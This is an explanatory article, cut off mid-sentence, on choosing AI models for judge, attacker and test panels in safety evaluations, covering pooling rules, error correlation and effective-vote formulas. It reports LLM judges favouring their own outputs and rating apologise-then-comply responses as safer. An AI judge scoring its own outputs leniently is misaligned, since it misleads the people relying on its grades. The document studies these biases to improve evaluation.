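# Choosing which AI models to include in a multi-model safety evaluation panel

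## What a panel of models does in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something it should not do, such as giving instructions for a weapon, encouraging self-harm or inventing a medical fact. Evaluators collect prompts, run the system on them and label each response as safe or harmful. People can do the labelling, but a dozen systems answering thousands of prompts produce more text than most teams can pay people to read. Evaluators therefore often use another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to label the responses. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, uses the simplest arrangement, in which one judge, a safety filter called LlamaGuard, scores the responses of every system.

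Other evaluations use several models where that benchmark used one. A panel is a set of AI models whose outputs evaluators pool in a single evaluation, and each model in it is a member. A judge panel is a panel whose members label or score other models' responses. One reason to use a judge panel is that a single judge can be badly wrong.

### Why one judge is not enough

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts. Trained annotators had already marked the safer response in each pair, and the judges agreed with them only 62 to 71% of the time. The study also asked the judges which was safer, a response or the same response with an apology in front ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"). The correct answer is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology by a net margin of 97 points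 out of 100, while Cohere's Command R preferred the version without it by 49. In a more realistic test, which added the apology to the responses of one of two competing systems, the win rate still moved by up to 15 points. Most of these judges would therefore rate a system that apologises and then complies as safer than it is, and an evaluator using only one of them would not notice the error.

A judge can also be lenient towards outputs like its own, which researchers call self-preference. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both write and grade 3,000 messages in mental-health, companion and coaching conversations, on a scale from 0 to 5. The Google judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave its own messages 4.14 on average, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Those two scored their own messages slightly low, by about 0.12 points each. Keeman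 and Keeman release their own judge model, so they have an interest in showing that the big models fail as judges, but this result comes from comparing the judges with one another and doesn't depend on their human rater.

Hiding the models' names doesn't seem to do much to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although one would have expected it to increase. Such bias is a bigger concern in safety work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a developer has a conflict of interest when it grades a safety-filtered model with a close relative of that model.

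Self-preference is not universal, though. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three judges, looked for it and found no strong pattern. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models acting as mental-health counsellors, didn't find it either, but it did find an arguably worse problem. Two judges from unrelated developers, labelling the same counsellor turns as harmful or not, agreed at close to coin-flip rates for five of the eight counsellor models. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, and even without it, the verdict can depend heavily on which judge the evaluator picks.

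Pooling judgments is supposed to correct individual errors. If one member is wrong about a response and the others are right, the others outvote it. This works only to the extent that members make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) finds that nine judges provide roughly as much information as two independent ones on language-inference tasks.

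### Four roles, and what a good choice means in each

Most writing about panels covers models used as judges, but evaluators also pool models as attackers, development models and systems under test. A model that is excellent in one of these roles may be a poor choice for another.

Judges label or score responses. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour across languages, three open-weight models vote on whether each response is harmful, and the majority decides. The panel agreed with human labels about 94% of the time when tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. A good panel judge agrees with people and, just as important, makes different errors from the other judges. To get this variety in one jury, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired Claude 3 Sonnet, which tended to favour the second response, with Llama 3 70B, which tended to favour the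 first, and added Command R Plus, the model least affected by irrelevant wording. That jury was more robust than the two they had chosen by size alone, though apologies and answer order still affected its judgments.

Attackers search for inputs that make a system fail. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had eight models write questions, some with false premises, about 500 text passages to draw out answers that the passages didn't support. Against Llama-3.1-70B, success rates ranged from 1.67% for the weakest attacker to 13.00% for the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, which is a small model. An attacker with a low success rate is still worth including if it finds failures that the others miss, while one that finds only the same failures as another attacker adds nothing.

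Evaluators use development models to help build the test. Suppose a team writes 5,000 candidate prompts, runs four models on them, and keeps only the 800 that at least one model answered harmfully. These four development models determine what the test contains, even though they don't appear in the results. If all four came from one developer, the test would contain only prompts on which that developer's models had failed, and its later models would probably look worse than their rivals even if they were equally safe. Good development models therefore fail in different ways from one another.

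Systems under test are the models whose safety the evaluation measures, like the eight counsellor models in *MHSafeEval*. Evaluators pool these models whenever they report an average failure rate or a ranking. The set needs to represent the models that the conclusion is about, regardless of how accurate they are. For example, a claim about "current chatbots" needs to include weak and popular models as well as the best ones.

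One model can hold several of these roles at once. In the study by Alotaibi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B wrote attacks, answered them and served on the jury. Reusing a model this way is cheap and common, but it can let self-preference bias the results.

### Three pooling rules

The evaluator combines the members' answers using a pooling rule. Under a majority vote, the evaluator uses the label that more than half of the members chose. Under averaging, the evaluator takes the mean of the members' scores. A third rule counts a response as harmful if any member flags it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes the usual convention for what it calls a jury as three or more judges, with a majority vote for yes-or-no labels and an average for scores.

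This choice can matter as much as which members are on the panel. In this invented example, three judges score five responses from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful), and a score of 5 or more counts as "harmful".

| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority vote | Average | Any member flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | safe | safe (1.0) | safe |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | harmful | harmful (8.0) | harmful |
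| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | harmful | safe (3.7) | harmful |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 3 | safe | harmful (5.7) | harmful |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe (3.0) | harmful |
| Failure rate | | | | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Majority voting and averaging give the same failure rate but count different responses as failures. Averaging reflects how extreme each judge's score is, so a single extreme score pushes response 4 past the threshold. The any-member rule doubles the failure rate. It misses the fewest failures but raises the most false alarms, and adding a member can raise the rate but never lower it.

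Gaps of this size occur in real evaluations. Alotaibi and colleagues used three judges to assess Llama-3.1-8B's answers and counted 5.52% as failures by majority vote, but only 1.93% when all three judges had to agree. They don't report the rate when an answer fails if any judge flags it, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The judges separately flagged 12.38%, 7.52% and 4.55% of answers, or 24.45 flags per 100 answers. Answers with three flags (1.93%) and with exactly two (3.59%) account for about 13 of those flags, which leaves 11.48% of answers with a single flag. In total, about 17% of answers drew at least one flag. The same judges and answers can therefore produce a failure rate of about 2%, 6% or 17%, depending on the voting rule.

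*RoPoLL* (2026) shows that averaging is the best rule when judges' errors centre on the truth and extreme errors are rare, but a consistently lenient judge breaks the first condition. With the scores from Keeman and Keeman, an equal-weight average over the three judges would still rate Gemini's messages about a third of a point higher than the other two judges do, because Gemini has a third of the weight. Evaluators can adjust the weights instead. *CAREBench* weights its three judges after calibration, which raised agreement with human annotators from 0.50 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

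### The vocabulary of choosing

To judge whether one judge is better than another, evaluators compare each judge's labels with reference labels. The reference label is the human answer for an item, either a single label, usually the majority view of several annotators, or the whole distribution of their labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the distribution. One of its datasets has 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human votes on whether it is toxic, and the reference is the share of "toxic" votes. A judge makes an error when its label differs from a single reference label, or to the degree that its label departs from a reference distribution. Before the main evaluation begins, evaluators compare candidate members or panels on a batch of human-labelled items called the calibration set.

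Error correlation measures how strongly two panel members tend to be wrong on the same items. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 items wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 4 errors by chance, and the correlation would be 0. If they share 12, it is 0.5, and if they share all 20, it is 1. The effective number of votes, calculated from these correlations, is the number of independent members that would carry as much information as the actual panel.

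People often use model family as an easy stand-in for error correlation. A family is a group of models that come from one developer or share a base model. A model can belong to two families under this definition. The Arabic model ALLaM has its own developers, but most of its versions start from Meta's Llama 2, so they also belong to the Llama family.

Three selection rules are common. Top-k selection fills a panel of size k with the k candidates that are individually most accurate on the calibration set. A second rule picks the best-fitting candidates, those whose labels lie closest to the distribution of human labels. The two rules are often nearly equivalent, but they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose a share p of annotators, more than half, calls a comment toxic. Under top-k selection, a judge that answers "not toxic" makes one error, whatever p is. Li and colleagues measure fit as squared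 distance from the human distribution, so the wrong answer adds 2(2p − 1) more distance than the right one. That is 0.2 when 55% of annotators said "toxic" and 1.8 when 95% did. The penalty is therefore nine times as large when the judge misses something nearly everyone saw as when it gets a close call wrong, which is arguably what a safety evaluator wants.

Random selection draws members by chance from the candidate pool. It needs no human labels at all, so it is the baseline that any cleverer rule has to beat. (Somebody still chose the pool, and a random draw from eight good candidates is hardly a blind one.)

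### Where judge panels came from

Later papers on judge panels usually cite *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Its models and prices are out of date, but its argument still shapes how people build panels. At the time, the default judge was GPT-4. The team, at Cohere, proposed using three smaller models from three developers instead: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They compared this panel with human judgments on six datasets, none of them about safety. Three contained questions that take a single search to answer, two contained questions that take several, and the sixth contained hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models.

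The panel beat GPT-4 in every comparison between them. On the Arena prompts, the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel's three members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which is the basis for the claim that the panel is "seven to eight times less expensive".

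The question-answering results look less decisive once the panel's own best member stands beside it. The figures are Cohen's kappa with human judgments.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Best single member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, single search | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| Bamboogle | not given | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |
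| HotpotQA, several searches | not given | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |

On three of the five sets, one member alone did slightly better than the panel, and all the gaps are small. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its score. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink the task, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa fell to 0.699 with the same prompt, mostly because GPT-3.5 did badly with the new wording. The panel with its own best prompt still beat GPT-4, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

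In later work, Kohli questions the 2024 paper's baseline, writing that it compared the panel with the average individual judge. That isn't quite right, since the paper's tables compare the panel with GPT-4 and with each member, but the underlying complaint is fair, because beating one popular large judge is easier than beating the best judge available. In Kohli's own tests, the best single judge matched or beat a panel of nine. Kohli grants, however, that nobody knows which judge is best without human labels to check against. The 2024 paper did not test how to pick a panel's members and left that to future work.

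That gap leaves anyone assembling a panel today with four questions: which models to include, whether choosing them carefully beats drawing them at random, how many are enough, and how the answers change when the models make the same mistakes.

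## Theory: what shared errors do to a panel

The idea that several judges beat one comes from a jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is then more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows through odd sizes. If independent judges each label 70% of responses correctly, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, of five 83.7% and of nine 90.1%.

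Adding two judges to a panel with an odd number of members can change the verdict only when the panel had split by a single vote. The new judges then correct a wrong verdict if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If all judges err independently and each is right with probability p, corrections outnumber new errors in the ratio p to 1 − p, or 7 to 3 when judges are right 70% of the time. But this assumes that the new judges are still right 70% of the time on the items the panel got wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the panel, most of those corrections don't happen.

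### How much correlation the theorem can take

Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so economists have long asked how much of the theorem holds when votes are not independent. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) reviews their answers. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority vote of a large group is still almost certain to be correct if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this result to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation becomes small as the group grows.

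That condition is plausible for a country, where most pairs of citizens never meet, but much less so for language models. The thirtieth model on a panel has probably learned from much of the same text as the other twenty-nine, so there is no reason to expect the average correlation to shrink towards zero.

Kohli cites a 1996 paper by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks for the claim that correlated voters can do worse than individuals, but Pivato describes that paper as being about strategic voting. A juror's vote matters only when the others are tied, and a tie is a clue about the evidence the others saw, so a juror who wants the right answer may have reason to vote against their own evidence. Strategic voting is a problem for human committees, but a judge model that sees one response and no other votes has little opportunity for it. It is still true that correlated voters can do worse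 than individuals. Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size, beyond which further members help.

### Counting effective votes

If nine correlated judges are worth fewer than nine independent ones, it is natural to ask how many they are worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked this about experts who give numerical estimates. They found that a set of dependent experts is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) put the question more bluntly in their title, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*

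For judge panels, Kohli answers it with a formula from survey statistics. Score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. Suppose these error scores have the same variance v for every judge, and let φ be the mean correlation over all pairs of judges. The average of k judges' error scores then has the variance

(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)φv] = v × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The term kv comes from the judges' own variances, and k(k − 1)φv comes from the covariances between them. The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

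n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of effective votes, n, falls from k with no correlation to 1 with complete correlation. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. For nine judges with the mean correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured on one language-inference dataset, the denominator is 4.128, so the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. Adding judges at the same mean correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

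| Judges | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Doubling a panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 adds less than a fifth of an effective vote. Keeping nine judges but reducing their correlation to 0.2 adds 1.3 effective votes at no extra running cost. If an evaluator can find less correlated judges, finding them is a far better use of effort than enlarging the panel.

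The ceiling applies only if new members are as correlated with the panel as the old ones are with each other. A different selection of models could have a lower φ and therefore a higher ceiling, so Kohli goes too far in writing that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes. The formula describes the variance of an average, so a panel with 2.2 effective votes need not have the same accuracy as a majority vote among two or three independent judges.

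### When the counts disagree

Kohli also counts votes as k/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between judges. It measures how much the errors vary along the direction in which they vary most. It is 1 when the judges are uncorrelated and k when they are identical. If no correlation is negative and every judge has the same average correlation with the others, λ equals 1 + (k − 1)φ and the two counts agree. Otherwise the eigenvalue count is lower, though for Kohli's nine judges the difference is small (2.16 against 2.18).

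The gap becomes large when a few judges form a bloc. For example, a panel might have nine judges, three of them close relatives with pairwise correlations of 0.9 and the other six uncorrelated with anyone. The mean correlation over all 36 pairs is only 0.075, so the first formula gives 5.6 effective votes. The largest eigenvalue is 2.8, which gives 3.2. For a plain average of the nine judges, 5.6 is the right figure, since only the mean correlation enters the variance. But the large eigenvalue still indicates a problem with the membership. Dropping two of the three relatives would improve the panel, because the remaining seven judges are uncorrelated and give seven effective votes.

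Li and colleagues use another count, the participation ratio, which depends on all the eigenvalues. This amounts to replacing φ in the formula with the average *squared* similarity between judges' errors. Squaring shrinks moderate correlations, so this count is usually higher. For Kohli's correlations, it would give about 3.9 votes, compared with 2.2 from the formula above.

A higher participation ratio doesn't guarantee a more accurate average, as Li and colleagues show with two hypothetical panels of four judges. The first panel has two pairs of judges. Errors are identical within each pair and uncorrelated between pairs. In the second panel, the errors of every two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The second panel has the higher participation ratio, 2.3 compared with 2.0, but the squared error of its average is 25% larger. The first formula ranks the panels correctly, giving 2.0 votes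 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Someone who plans to average the judges' labels should therefore use the plain correlations, and treat the participation ratio as a description of how varied the errors are.

### The floor under an averaged score

The same algebra covers judges who give scores instead of yes-or-no labels, and it shows what to expect from random selection. Take a pool of candidates and look at each one's error on every item, meaning the gap between its score and the human reference. Let v be the average variance of these errors and c the average covariance between two different candidates. Now draw m members at random. The variance of their average error contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m², so its expected value is

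[mv + m(m − 1)c] / m² = c + (v − c)/m

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The first term, c, is a floor that no panel size removes.

Suppose judges score harm from 0 to 10, with v = 4 and c = 1.6. One judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. For a random panel of three, the expected variance is 2.4, which is a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. For a random panel of nine, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.7 for nine independent judges. Adding more judges from a pool like this one would not bring the panel's standard deviation below about 1.3 points on average.

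The floor is a property of the whole pool of models, so a deliberately chosen panel can fall below it if its members' errors overlap less than those of a typical pair, and a poorly chosen panel can end up above it.

Variance also leaves out any error that stays the same from item to item. Li and colleagues decompose the panel's squared error into the sum of its squared average error and the variance just described. If every judge in the pool scores harmful responses a point too low, the panel's average will also be a point too low, however many judges it includes.

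In principle, evaluators could do better than a plain average by giving less weight to judges whose errors overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tried this on forecasts of American economic output from four econometric models. They estimated the variances and correlations of the models' errors from the previous 20 quarters and calculated the weights that should minimise the combined error. The plain average did better in seven of eight comparisons. For output one quarter ahead, before adjusting for inflation, it missed by an average of 3.55 percentage points, while the weighted forecast missed by 4.23. When correlations are high, small mistakes in estimating them produce large changes in the weights. A calibration set of several hundred labelled responses gives steadier estimates than 20 quarters of data, but the weights can still be unstable when the judges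 are highly correlated.

### Three judges at 70%

Calculating the chance that a panel reaches the wrong verdict requires a model of how judges' errors coincide, because effective votes and variances don't give that chance directly. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability q that any given judge gets it right, and judges err independently on that item. The more q varies across items, the more the judges' errors coincide. The model draws q from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/φ − 1.

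For judges who are right 70% of the time with correlation 0.4, s is 1.5, α is 1.05 and β is 0.45. The probability that all three are right is

α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)] = (1.05 × 2.05 × 3.05) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) ≈ 0.50

Putting β in place of α in the numerator gives the probability that all three are wrong, about 0.12.

| Judges who are right | Independent | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
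| All three | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Two | 44.1% | 22.1% |
| One | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| None | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| **Majority right** | **78.4%** | **72.2%** |

Correlation cuts the panel's benefit by almost three quarters, from 8.4 points to 2.2. The effect is even worse at the bottom of the table, where correlation more than quadruples the chance that all three judges miss a violation.

Adding more judges barely improves accuracy. In the same model, a majority vote of five judges is right 72.9% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 73.6% of the time, and no panel exceeds about 75%. On roughly a quarter of the items, q is below one half, so a typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Pivato reports the general version of this result. Sven Berg and Ladha each studied juries whose errors spread like a contagion, following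 a Pólya urn process, which produces the beta-binomial distribution. Such a jury is more reliable than one member but never approaches certainty.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the beta-binomial model on real juries, each made by sampling one judge model several times. They used two datasets in which a judge picks the better of two responses. Predictions that assumed independence missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on the other, while the beta-binomial missed by 0.8 and 0.4. This close fit somewhat overstates how well the beta-binomial predicts, because they estimated the correlation from the same votes. Repeated votes from one model are also much more strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.97 here) than votes from different models. For juries of different models, they report only that accuracy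 was lower than predicted under independence.

The beta-binomial is also only one model of how errors can coincide. Kaniovski found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy, and showed how to calculate the best and worst cases for a given accuracy and correlation. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, the majority can be right between 57.4% and 82.6% of the time. In the worst case, two judges often err together and outvote the third. In the best case, a judge errs either alone, which leaves the majority right, or along with both others. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so an evaluator with a calibration set should count how often the whole panel gets an item wrong rather than rely on φ alone.

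### The best panel depends on the pooling rule

So far the panel has mostly decided by majority. Suppose instead that it counts a response as harmful if any judge flags it, and that the 70% accuracy applies to both harmful and safe responses. Each judge then misses 30% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. The panel misses a harmful response only if all three judges miss it, but one judge's mistake is enough to flag a safe response.

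| Pooling rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.4 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member flags | 2.7% | 12.2% | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 27.8% | 21.6% | 27.8% |
| All members flag | 65.7% | 50.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% |

Under the any-member rule, correlation raises misses but lowers false alarms, because judges who err together raise their false alarms on the same responses. Whether the rule is a good choice depends on what the evaluation is for. If the correlated panel judges 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, the any-member rule misses about 6 violations and raises about 475 false alarms, while a majority vote misses about 14 and raises about 264. If people will review everything the panel flags, and a missed violation is dangerous, the any-member rule might be worth the extra work. Both rules are far too inaccurate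 for publishing a failure rate, because the true rate is 5%, but the majority vote gives 30% and the any-member rule gives 52%.

The voting rule also affects which judges are worth including. Consider a judge that recognises encouragement of self-harm very well, never flags anything else and almost never raises a false alarm. Under the any-member rule, it catches violations that the other judges miss and adds almost no false alarms. In a majority vote of three, its correct flag changes the result only if a second judge agrees, and because it votes "safe" on every other kind of harm, it can help outvote a judge that correctly flags a violation.

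Even when accuracy and pairwise correlation are fixed, the two pooling rules can favour opposite panels. When errors are arranged to give majority voting its highest accuracy, 82.6%, all three judges are wrong 17.4% of the time. When they are arranged to give it its lowest, 57.4%, all three are wrong only 4.8% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to choose the pooling rule before comparing candidate panels.

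### Hard items and shared training

Judges can have correlated errors without having learned anything from one another, because some responses are harder to label than others. Suppose every judge labels 95% of the easy half of the responses correctly, but only 45% of the hard half. Suppose also that the judges err independently on each response. Over the whole set, each judge is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.30, all of it due to the mix of easy and hard responses.

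A majority vote is right 70.9% of the time with three of these judges and 68.9% with nine. With an enormous panel, accuracy would fall to 50%, because the majority would be right on every clear response and wrong on every murky one. Swapping one such judge for another would not change these figures, because the same responses would be murky for the replacement.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why this problem is so common. Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent once the truth is fixed. But jurors all base their votes on the same evidence, not on the truth itself, so misleading evidence will mislead most of them.

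Judge models are in the same position with a transcript. Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of a medicine that is safe for an adult but dangerous for a small child, and the conversation never mentions who will take it. All the judges lack that fact, and adding a judge from a different developer doesn't supply it. The evaluator can add the missing context, write a clearer definition of harm or send the item to a person. A much more capable judge might also do better on some unclear items because it finds them easier, but a judge from another developer that has the same difficulties with them would not help.

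Judges with shared training can make the same error even when the transcript contains the information they need, because they have learned to misread it in the same way. They may have picked up the same stereotype from the web, or one may have learned from another's outputs. A panel whose judges all share such a bias would gain from replacing one of them with a judge that lacks it. GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards apologies looks like this type of error, since Command R didn't share it.

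The floor c in the variance formula combines these two causes, so a selection rule can lower only part of it. To separate them, Kohli sorted items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. Shuffling preserves the correlation due to difficulty and removes the rest. On those language-inference items, it removed most of the correlation. This is encouraging for anyone trying to choose better members, but the test doesn't separate the two causes cleanly. It counts an item as easy if people find it easy, even if every model finds it hard, so some of the correlation that seems to come from shared training may come from items that are hard for every available model.

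### Why a panel can fall below its best member

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally likely to be right. When they aren't, a panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even if every error is independent. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is 3.2 points below the best judge alone.

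The weaker judges matter only when they agree with each other against the best one. If they are right and the best judge is wrong, the panel gains. If they are wrong and the best judge is right, the panel loses. So the panel beats its best member only when

P(best wrong, both others right) > P(best right, both others wrong)

If three judges make independent errors and the best is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is more accurate than the best judge alone only when the other two, assuming they are equally accurate, are each right more than 75% of the time. If they are each right 80% of the time, the panel is right 92.8% of the time.

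Correlation can upset this balance in two ways. If the two 80% judges always give the same answer, they outvote the best judge every time they disagree with it, and the panel's accuracy drops to 80%. If they miss everything the best judge misses, plus some items of their own, the left side of the inequality is zero and the panel cannot beat its best member. This second pattern is quite likely when all the judges tend to fail on the same hard items and the best one fails on fewer of them.

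A panel can beat its average member much more easily than its best member. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, worked out which spread of individual abilities makes a group most or least accurate. For three independent judges who average 70% accuracy, the panel's accuracy is lowest when all three are at 70%, and it still reaches 78.4%. Judges at 90%, 60% and 60% reach 79.2% together, well above their average but almost 11 points below the best of them. An evaluator who can identify the best judge would do better to use it alone. Without labels good enough to identify it, the panel's 79.2% is still better than the 70% expected from picking one judge at random.

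## Theory: which member to add next

Evaluators usually build a panel one model at a time, starting with a judge they trust. If the panel averages its members' scores, they can use an exact test to determine whether adding a given candidate would help. They can also use the test to understand when the usual selection rules work.

### Testing one candidate

Take a panel of k judges that averages scores with equal weights. On each item, let e be the panel's error, which is its average score minus the human reference, and let x be the candidate's error. Let E be the mean of e² over all items, v the mean of x², and g the mean of the product xe. Once the candidate joins, the panel's error on an item is (ke + x)/(k + 1), so its mean squared error is

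(k²E + 2kg + v) / (k + 1)²

The candidate helps only if this is less than E. Multiplying both sides by (k + 1)² and cancelling k²E gives

v + 2kg < (2k + 1)E

Here v is the candidate's inaccuracy, and g is the overlap between its errors and the panel's. The overlap is large when the candidate and the panel err on the same items in the same direction. Dividing g by √(vE) turns it into a correlation.

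The smallest case is a panel of one judge with E = 1, where v + 2g has to be below 3.

| Candidate | v | Correlation | g | v + 2g | New panel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| Weaker but different | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.69 |
| Much weaker, equally different | 4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 1.35 |

Adding the near-copy barely helps, even though it is as accurate as the original judge. Adding a judge with 50% more error than the original cuts the panel's error by almost a third, because it makes mostly different mistakes. The judge with an error of 4 does too, but it is so inaccurate that adding it makes the panel worse than the original judge alone. At a correlation of 0.1, a candidate helps only if its own error is below about 2.7.

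Overlap matters more in larger panels because, when the test is written as g < E + (E − v)/(2k), the term containing v shrinks as k grows. For example, if nine judges each have an error of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, their average has an error of 0.467. Adding a tenth judge of the same kind lowers this to 0.460. Adding a judge with an error of 2.5 but half the overlap (g = 0.2) instead lowers it to 0.439. But adding an exact copy of an existing member raises it from 0.467 to 0.472, because the copy doubles that member's weight.

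To run the test, an evaluator needs only a table of the mean products of errors for every pair of candidates. The overlap g is the average of the candidate's products with each current member. Li and colleagues show that a panel's error is the sum of all its entries in the table divided by k², so once every candidate has labelled the calibration set, the evaluator can calculate the error of any panel without running a model again.

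Constant biases count as overlap too, so a judge that is too strict can be a good addition to a lenient panel. Suppose the current judge scores one point too low on average and has random errors with variance 1, so E is 2. Adding a candidate with the same bias and unrelated random errors of the same variance reduces the panel's error to 1.5. If the candidate instead scores one point too high on average, the panel's error falls to 0.5.

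The test also tolerates noisy human labels. Li and colleagues point out that an error in the reference shifts every judge's measured error by the same amount. If these reference errors have variance n and are unrelated to the judges' errors, they add n to each of E, v and g. This adds (2k + 1)n to both sides of the inequality, which cancels out. A few annotators per item may therefore be enough to choose members, even if they are too few to measure the panel's accuracy. The added terms don't cancel if the annotators and the models share a misconception.

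### When each selection rule wins

Most selection rules use only part of this test. Best-fitting selection uses v but not overlap. Top-k selection is similar but uses accuracy instead of v. Most-different selection, which picks the candidates whose errors correlate least with one another, does not use v. Random selection uses neither v nor overlap.

An invented pool of 13 judges shows how much error each omission adds. Four strong judges have an error of 1, eight ordinary judges have an error of 1.3, and one erratic judge has an error of 4 that is uncorrelated with the other judges' errors. Errors have a correlation of 0.3 between all other pairs, although the four strong judges might be close relatives, with correlations of 0.9 among themselves. The table gives the mean squared error of a panel of three.

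| How the evaluator picks three judges | Strong judges are near-copies (0.9) | Strong judges are unrelated (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Most different | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Random, on average | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Best judge first, then the candidate that lowers E most | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Best-fitting selection is the best rule when the strong judges are unrelated and the worst when they are near-copies. It ties with random selection when the correlation among the strong judges is about 0.53. In general, it is optimal for an averaging panel when every pair of candidates has the same non-negative correlation, because a higher v then raises every term in the panel's error. Most-different selection does badly in this example because it always picks the erratic judge. It works when the candidates are about equally accurate and differ only in how much they overlap.

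Random selection does well in the first column because it rarely picks several near-copies. Only about one draw in five contains two or more of the four relatives, whereas best-fitting selection takes three every time. Picking near-copies is a realistic risk because the best models on a task often come from the same developer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reports that top-k selection from its pool for medical questions chose four OpenAI models in a row.

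The average error of a random draw falls to 0.66, close to the best possible 0.64, if the evaluator drops the erratic judge and allows at most one of the four relatives. This requires a rough check for terrible judges and a list of who made each model, but no estimates of correlation. A selection rule that needs hundreds of human labels should have to do better than a random draw with these two restrictions.

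### What disagreement is worth

It is tempting to skip the pairwise table and look for judges who disagree. The main formal support for doing so is the ambiguity decomposition, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. For a panel that averages scores, it states that on every item

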